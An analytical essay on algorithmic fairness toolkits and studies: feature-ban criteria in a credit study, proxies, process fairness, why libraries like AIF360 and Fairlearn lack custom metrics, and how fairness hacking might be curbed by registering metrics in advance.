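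The prototype scored feature rules by the percentage that the model followed. A model that broke a rule against using gender but followed four others would score 80 per cent, and a participant who tolerated a 25 per cent shortfall would see the verdict "fair". The published formulas are stricter, because a single broken rule makes the whole criterion fail. Someone who thinks a model should never use gender probably intends the strict version.

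### Workload, comprehension and the influence of the study's design

Participants rated their workload at 7.0 out of 21 on average, which Luo and colleagues describe as low. The figure averages six scales, including physical demand, which hardly matters for this task and scored 2.7. Mental demand averaged 11.9 and effort 10.6. After the session, participants averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a ten-question test about fairness concepts.

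These are good results for a hard task, but a researcher was there throughout to explain the metrics, help with wording and write code, so the study doesn't show what people could do alone. The group was also unusually well educated. Of the 18 people, 11 had a master's degree and five worked in computing. The researchers had recruited the participants through a university's notices and social media.

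The metric cards may have influenced the criteria, since 23 of the 47 used metrics from the cards. Luo and colleagues tried to limit this by asking for each person's own idea of fairness first and presenting the cards as examples. Feedback from their pilot sessions suggested that the cards didn't influence people, but a comparison group without cards would have given better evidence.

The introduction could partly explain the bans, which appeared neither on the cards nor in the prototype. Participants had just heard which features the model used and how much each one mattered, so it was natural to think about fairness in those terms.

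All the criteria also concern credit. People might want different rules in medicine, where a patient's sex can be relevant to a diagnosis. However, *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a study in which people's judgements about using features were mostly consistent across six kinds of decision, including loans, bail and hospital resources.

### Proxies and the case for judging the process

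Banning a feature leaves its proxies in place. Suppose a bank removes gender from its model but refuses everyone who works part-time and accepts everyone else. If 60 per cent of the women and 20 per cent of the men work part-time, the bank accepts 40 per cent of the women and 80 per cent of the men, which is a statistical parity difference of −0.40.

The remaining features vary in how much they reveal. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, removed gender from data on 30,000 credit customers in Taiwan and trained models to guess it from the other features. The best model had an AUC of 0.65, meaning it would rank a random man and a random woman correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is a modest result, and their credit models produced nearly equal outcomes for men and women, although Navya and colleagues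 treat the AUC as proof of hidden discrimination. Features that reveal gender create a risk of unfair decisions, but finding out whether the decisions are unfair requires measuring the outcomes.

A bank could also ban the proxies. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) describes this as perhaps the most lenient reading of American credit law, under which a scoring system is presumed fair if its inputs are neither protected attributes nor proxies for them. It is difficult to decide where to stop banning inputs, because some carry information about a protected attribute and also help to predict default, as the credit limit and the latest bill did for gender in the Taiwanese data.

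Supporters of feature rules can reply that fairness includes the process as well as the result. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, proposed measuring this in 2018 by asking people about each feature:

Process fairness = share of people who consider it fair to use every feature in the model

If 90 per cent of people accept the use of savings and 60 per cent accept the use of telephone, a model that uses both can score at most 0.6. Adding a feature can never raise the score, so a bank that wanted a high score would have to leave out useful but unpopular features.

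In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) object that a list of inputs doesn't describe how a model decides. They instead take similar people from two groups and compare how much each feature contributed to the model's predictions for them. This method can detect a model that relies on income for men and marital status for women, but it doesn't measure whether a bank's customers accept the use of marital status at all.

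*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) also reports evidence that people value procedure for more than the mistakes it prevents. In the experiment, 1,919 American job seekers chose between pairs of hiring systems. Offering rejected applicants a review by a human raised the chance that someone chose a system by about 16 percentage points. The effect was about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. If people wanted the review only to correct errors, the effect should have been larger at the higher error rate. The experiment concerned appeals and audits in hiring, so it supports rules about a credit model's inputs only by analogy.

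A ban remains ineffective against proxies, but a bank can fix the outcome and still seem unfair to its customers. For example, OxonFair can equalise approval rates by setting a different threshold for each gender, which requires the information that many participants wanted to exclude. Eight of the 18 participants wrote criteria for both the process and the outcome, and a bank would need both kinds to detect the part-time rule and the use of gender.

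### Earlier studies of people defining metrics

*I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier study in which much the same team asked lay people to choose fairness metrics for a credit model. For each feature they cared about, participants could pick one of eight metrics or "custom". They made 128 choices, of which 28 were custom, mostly combinations of existing metrics. Nobody chose demographic parity. The most popular metric, with 31 choices, was counterfactual fairness, which here means that changing one feature and nothing else leaves the prediction the same. Themis's causal score, available since 2017, measures almost exactly this.

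That study covered only outcomes, and the researchers set aside some or all of what seven of its 30 participants said, because it concerned which features the model should use. The 2026 study allowed such criteria, and 12 of 18 people wrote them. The samples are small and the tasks differed, but researchers who offer only outcome metrics are likely to underestimate how many people want rules about features.

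An earlier tool, FairHIL, included a formula builder where users combined features with arithmetic. Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Responsible AI*, showed it to nine data scientists and eight loan officers at a bank. Seven of the data scientists and four of the loan officers said they would use it, though this is weaker evidence than seeing them build a working metric. The data scientists wanted to add missing metrics. The loan officers wanted to calculate whether each applicant could afford the loan and accept those who could, regardless of age or citizenship, which requires a new column in the data more than a new fairness formula.

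Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024), in *Recommend Me?*, asked 13 content creators and dating-app users to design metrics in words, without giving them a credit model or a list of features. One creator proposed that average exposure should differ by no more than 5 per cent between demographic groups, which a toolkit could compute easily. A dating-app user wanted to count how often the app showed people profiles they had already ruled out, such as men shown to a woman looking only for women. This measure depends on each user's stated preferences, so a comparison of group averages would not capture it.

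Participants in these focus groups struggled to justify their thresholds, and some of their aims conflicted. An illustrator thought it unfair that Instagram allowed AI-generated art, while a participant who made such art thought a ban would be unfair. In the 2026 credit study, each person worked alone with a researcher, so nobody had to reconcile different participants' criteria. Lay people did negotiate in the team's *EARN Fairness* (2024), but over existing metrics.

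## Why most toolkits lack custom metrics and bias models

The most common criterion people wrote in the credit-rating study was a ban on certain inputs. Checking such a ban takes one line of Python, but hardly any toolkit lets users state one, so programming difficulty explains little of why the feature is missing.

Toolkits also differ in what they lack. AIF360, Fairlearn and several newer libraries accept a metric written in code, but they have no notation for people who don't program and no way to keep a bias model separate from the data. Most of the 27 research tools in the survey by d'Aloisio and colleagues have neither, at least by the survey's scores. The evidence about causes is indirect and comes from the data developers test on, how people use the libraries, and the work that a notation requires.

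### Three familiar datasets

Developers tested at least 16 of the 27 tools on Adult, German credit or COMPAS, and nine of those 16 on all three. The true numbers are probably higher, because d'Aloisio and colleagues list only the datasets that three or more tools share, and they list none for MANILA, which they themselves ran on COMPAS and German credit.

Testing tools on the same data encourages developers to keep definitions fixed. They usually want to show that a new tool beats older ones, which requires using the same data, sensitive attribute, outcome and metric. Letting users define something else doesn't help with this comparison, because earlier tools have no scores for the new definitions. MODNESS had this problem with the code libraries and the Arduino components, where its developers had no other tool's results to compare with their own.

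If this were the main cause, tools tested on other data should let users define more, but the survey's scores don't show that. Three of the 16 benchmark tools have a tick for bias models, custom metrics or metric composition, almost the same share as two of the other 11. However, those three ticks (for Themis, Fairway and FairML) are the doubtful ones. Without them, the count is none of 16 against two of 11, which fits the explanation better, though a difference of two tools could easily be chance.

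Astraea is one of those two, and its history gives the explanation some support. Its developers worked with sentences, which don't come with a table showing which people belong to which group. They therefore had to give users a way to describe the groups, which became the grammar.

The general libraries also come with few datasets. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) counts eight in AIF360, six in Fairlearn, 11 in Aequitas Flow and seven in ABCFair, a benchmark for comparing mitigation methods. The paper criticises toolkits for often treating datasets as "ancillary components", and says the three most popular datasets have contrived prediction tasks, noisy data and severe coding mistakes. Its own collection, FairGround, has 44 datasets, though these include four versions of German credit and ten tables from a single source.

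More data would not by itself produce custom metrics. Simson and colleagues trained 5,440 models on 136 combinations of a dataset and one or more sensitive attributes, but judged every model's fairness by equalized odds and demographic parity. The combinations do show that a dataset offers more choice of sensitive attributes than the usual benchmarks suggest. For the German credit dataset, for example, d'Aloisio and colleagues list only gender as a sensitive attribute, while other researchers have used age or foreign-worker status. A bias model would record which attribute the assessor chose and why.

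### What people do with the libraries

Das and colleagues studied how programmers use 13 Python fairness libraries, including AIF360, Fairlearn and the Aequitas audit toolkit. In March 2025 they searched GitHub for projects that load at least one of them. Of 1,885 candidates, 204 actually used one, and those uses fell into 17 categories. About 71 per cent of these projects were tutorials or exercises. The other 60 dealt with practical problems such as credit approval, police use of force, restaurant inspections and keeping patients in HIV care.

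Ten of the 60 projects called a group fairness metric directly, and none used any other kind of fairness metric, such as one for individuals or subgroups. The other 50 used what Das and colleagues call utility metrics, which are supporting figures (such as the number of false positives) from which a programmer can build a custom metric.

Das and colleagues found the metrics in those 50 projects by matching function names in the code, and they don't count how many projects compared the figures between groups, so the projects don't prove that most programmers build their own fairness measures. They also use the label "metric" loosely. One of their examples of a utility metric is a function that converts a file of comments, and they concede that it has no effect on fairness.

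The police project contains a home-made measure, and it has a problem. The developer wanted to know whether ethnicity affected the use of force, and the code that Das and colleagues print includes this line:

```python
np.abs(valid_metric.disparate_impact() - 0.5)
```

Disparate impact is a ratio whose fair value is 1, but this line returns 0.5 when both groups have the same rate. When one group's rate is half the other's, it returns 0, which many readers would take for perfect fairness. The code also treats the value 1 in a weapon-possession column as favourable without saying whom that outcome favours. With a bias model, the developer would at least have had to record this.

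Das and colleagues also analysed 4,212 issue discussions (989 reports and 3,223 comments) from the libraries' GitHub pages. Software grouped the texts by shared words, and the researchers named the groups. A third of the discussions were about using datasets, and a fifth asked for opinions, such as which metric to use. Some users wanted new metrics, but they asked the maintainers to add them to the library.

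One of the study's main findings is that developers struggle to understand what fairness means in a given context. The topic of that name makes up only about 2 per cent of the discussions, judging by the published shares, and its given example is a suggestion to reconsider the words "bias" and "prejudice" in a library's introduction. The requests for opinions are better evidence of confusion, since many people asked which fairness problems to look for.

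The sample leans towards programmers who already get by with code, because people such as admissions officers don't file reports on GitHub. Das and colleagues had no access to companies' private code, and they excluded practical projects with only one contributor. The study therefore can't show how many people gave up on a library because they couldn't express their concerns in it.

### What practitioners want

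In an earlier study, Deng and colleagues observed 11 industry practitioners who had encountered fairness problems in their jobs but had never used a fairness toolkit. Each built a model to decide which pupils at Portuguese secondary schools should get extra tutoring. They then explored Fairlearn and AIF360 for about half an hour, chose one, and tried to assess and improve their model with it while thinking aloud. A separate online survey received 21 to 56 answers per question.

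Seven of the 11 participants initially framed the task as predicting a number, such as a grade. Five of these switched to a yes-or-no prediction after seeing that the toolkits supported it better. One said this made it easier to follow Fairlearn's example. Only two participants objected to choosing the type of problem to suit the software.

This makes the usage figures hard to interpret. If people change the question to suit the toolkit, their code will contain standard metrics even if those metrics didn't match their original concern. Low use of custom metrics may partly result from what the toolkits offer.

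Most participants also copied code from the examples, and only one thought through what the choice of metric or sensitive attribute implied. The small stock of datasets therefore has more influence than it might seem, because people who copy code from a tutorial on the Adult dataset also adopt its groups and outcome.

Participants in the study wanted advice from domain experts, guidance for their particular use, and charts or reports they could show to colleagues who weren't engineers. None of them asked for a formal language. Of 27 survey respondents, 21 would bring in legal experts on a fairness issue and 20 would bring in experts on the business. Some participants have a use for custom metrics, but code is good enough for them. One needed methods for a recommender system, which neither toolkit had, and looked at the source code as a starting point for writing them. In the survey, 19 people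 said they would rather build or extend their own tools.

Seven participants wanted to make the model fair by removing or ignoring features such as gender. Deng and colleagues class this as a common trap because it leaves proxies for those features in place. Lay people in the credit study also wrote this rule more often than any other, so two quite different groups wanted a kind of criterion that the libraries don't offer. A toolkit that let users state this rule could also warn them about proxies when they did so.

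Other interviews suggest that demand is weak even for the standard metrics. Of the 26 practitioners interviewed for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), only two or three used explicit fairness metrics (the paper's tables differ), and about 11 relied on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy. In another interview study, which Mim summarises, 20 practitioners were asked about toolkits and mainly wanted support for more kinds of model and an easier fit with their existing work. Developers who listened to these users would have had little reason to build a notation for bias models.

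Lay people give a different answer when asked, as their criteria for credit show. Luo and colleagues had little earlier work to draw on when they first offered a custom option, so they made it an open form, and a researcher wrote down what each person said.

### Eight numbers that are easy to automate

Standard metrics need very little information. With a yes-or-no prediction, a yes-or-no outcome and two groups, a whole dataset reduces to eight counts. For the invented bank, they are:

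| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, and the model accepts | 120 | 40 |
| Repaid, but the model refuses | 30 | 10 |
| Defaulted, but the model accepts | 10 | 10 |
| Defaulted, and the model refuses | 40 | 40 |

The usual group metrics all follow from this table:

Statistical parity difference = 50/100 − 130/200 = −0.15

Equal opportunity difference = 40/50 − 120/150 = 0

Predictive parity difference = 40/50 − 120/130 = −0.12

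The code for these calculations is the same whether the table is about loans, bail or university places. A developer can therefore write and test the metrics once and offer them for use in every domain.

Domain-specific fairness concerns often depend on information that the table's eight counts don't include. Two banks could have the same counts even if one bank's wrongful refusals cost women twice as much as the other's. The counts also leave out which inputs the model used and how badly each applicant needed the loan. To account for any of these, a toolkit needs another column of data or another kind of input, and the developer of a general toolkit can't know in advance which ones a user will need.

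Turning real data into such a table also requires decisions. d'Aloisio and colleagues state that all the available fairness metrics are defined on binary data, so MODNESS converts a library's popularity and its ranking into zeros and ones. Simson and colleagues also converted all their datasets to binary form, because some of the seven mitigation methods they tested would not run otherwise. By default, their software sorts people into a majority and a minority, which is convenient but discards any differences between the smaller groups.

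The survey's scores suggest that a toolkit doesn't have to give up automation to let users define more. All five tools with a tick for any kind of user definition also have one for automation, and the five tools without an automation tick have none of the others. The automation scores are unreliable, but working software also supports this conclusion. Fairlearn applies any suitable function to any number of groups, and MODNESS generates a complete program from a user-defined formula.

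Toolkits can calculate custom metrics automatically, but such metrics weaken automatic guidance and often rule out automatic mitigation. A decision tree can lead only to metrics that its designers know about. A library can supply a sensible target and tolerance for statistical parity, but users have to supply both for a new measure, and MODNESS's own developers got the target wrong in their recommender examples. Mitigation is harder still because most mitigation algorithms work only for particular definitions of fairness.

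### Coders, domain experts and the cost of a notation

Most toolkits help the data scientists who write the program, but not the domain and legal experts who define the bias. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) names AIF360 and Fairlearn as examples of toolkits made for data scientists. Data scientists can already write custom metrics in Python, which suits them better than a form with six kinds of function. Domain and legal experts would benefit from a simpler notation, but they rarely choose the software.

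The people affected are also hard to involve afterwards. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) cites several studies in which practitioners struggled most with including them in decisions about measurement. It also cites evidence that the public interprets the same metric differently depending on how it is explained. Giving people a notation doesn't ensure that they understand what they write with it. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* calls this understanding an untested assumption behind earlier prototypes. "Untested" is slightly too strong, because participants in the credit study did well on a quiz, though they took it after a long session with a researcher.

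The practitioners in Deng et al.'s study wanted something to show their colleagues. A bias model might be more useful for this than for letting non-programmers work alone. A lending expert who would never write a bias model could still read one and notice that it names the wrong group. This claim is weaker than the one MODNESS's developers make, but more plausible.

A notation also takes continuing work to maintain. When Fairlearn's users write a new metric, its maintainers don't have to change the toolkit. MODNESS needs a metamodel, a grammar, code templates and a class of Python functions. To add a function such as a median, its developers would have to extend the metamodel and the class, and probably the grammar and templates too. They also have to keep the generated code working with new versions of AIF360.

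Most open-source fairness projects on GitHub are inactive, and two people wrote all of MODNESS. A small team that has to choose between fixing a broken installation and developing a notation for custom metrics and bias models that has no known users will sensibly choose the fix. None of this proves that toolkits lack such a notation because of the effort required, since developers who never thought of one would have produced the same software.

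### Choosing a metric that the system passes

There are also reasons to leave out custom metrics. If every bank defines its own measure, customers and regulators can't compare banks, and researchers can't combine results. A developer can also try measures until one gives a good result and report only that one.

Meding and Hagendorff (2023) describe two versions of this practice in *Fairness Hacking*. In one, the developer keeps the metric but adds or removes sensitive attributes until the result looks right. In the other, the attributes stay fixed and the developer searches for a metric that the system passes. They use the COMPAS dispute, in which the company and its critics each had a metric that supported their side, to show how the second could work. They don't accuse either side of doing it deliberately.

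The first version resembles p-hacking, in which a researcher runs many statistical tests and publishes the ones that succeed. Meding and Hagendorff simulate a dataset of 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes. At the usual 5 per cent level, about 50 of those attributes should show a "significant" gap by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests:

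Corrected level = 0.05 / number of tests

This correction reduces false alarms about fair systems, but it can also hide unfairness. The bank's gap of −0.15 has a standard error of about 0.06, which gives a p-value of about 0.013. If the bank tests only gender, the gap is significant at 0.05. If it adds four attributes that nobody was worried about, the corrected level falls to 0.01 and the same gap is no longer significant. A company that wants to look fair therefore has a reason to test more attributes. Meding and Hagendorff similarly note that the person doing the hacking may want either result.

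Custom metrics make the second version easier because they allow an unlimited number of possible measures. For the bank's refusal cost, a change as small as dividing by a different number reverses which group seems worse off, and both formulas sound reasonable in a report.

But excluding custom metrics does little to prevent selective reporting. AIF360 has about 70 built-in methods, and a developer free to choose among them can already report equalized odds and omit the gap in acceptance rates. To prevent this, a regulator has to prescribe the measure, as New York's rule on hiring software does. Even then, a developer can optimize for that measure and neglect whatever it leaves out.

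Results from standard metrics are also less comparable than the metrics' names suggest. The formula Simson and colleagues give for the equalized odds difference compares only true positive rates, which most people would call equal opportunity. Fairlearn's version also takes false positive rates into account, so the two figures measure different things under the same name.

The choice of data matters just as much. Of the seven mitigation methods that Simson and colleagues compare, three never come first on either fairness measure on Adult, COMPAS and German credit, but every method comes first on at least one dataset in the full collection. A researcher who used only the three familiar datasets would have comparable results but might dismiss a method that works well on other data.

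### Fixing the metric in advance

Some of science's remedies for p-hacking also apply to fairness assessment. A researcher can register the plan with a neutral party before running the experiment and publish the result whatever it is. A bank could do the same by filing its choice of groups, fairness formula and tolerance with an auditor before anyone calculates a gap between the groups.

A written bias model would suit this purpose because it doesn't depend on a dataset, so the bank can finish it before the data arrive. The bank would also have to fix the metric and tolerance at that point, since if it fixed only the groups, it could still choose a convenient formula later. This reverses part of the objection, because a developer can hide a choice more easily in a Python script than in a short document that a legal expert has read and dated.

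The bank may still have tried several metrics privately before registering one. An auditor could reduce this risk by using recent loans that the developers haven't seen. The registered metric may also turn out to be a mistake, like MODNESS's target for the library recommender. The bank should then be able to change it if it publishes the original result and the reason for the change.

Reporting standard metrics beside the custom one addresses comparability more directly. The bank would publish its acceptance gap of −0.15, its equalized odds gap of 0 and its refusal-cost gap of $100. Readers could compare banks on the first two figures, and the third would add information that those two leave out. A bank that invented a flattering metric would still have to report the standard ones, even if they were unflattering.

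The bank should also say how many measures it calculated and how uncertain each one is. Meding and Hagendorff recommend confidence intervals, which few fairness studies include. The 95 per cent interval for the acceptance gap runs from about −0.27 to −0.03, so 300 borrowers are too few to show whether the gap is trivial or very large, whichever metric the bank prefers.

These remedies depend on someone enforcing them. Meding and Hagendorff call the defences against switching metrics "still in their infancy". Statistical corrections are not enough, because two metrics may disagree for good reasons rather than by chance. Someone has to judge whether the reason given for a metric is good. Under the Veritas method in Singapore, firms are asked for such reasons and colleagues comment on them, but a colleague who wants the model to pass is a weaker check than an outsider.
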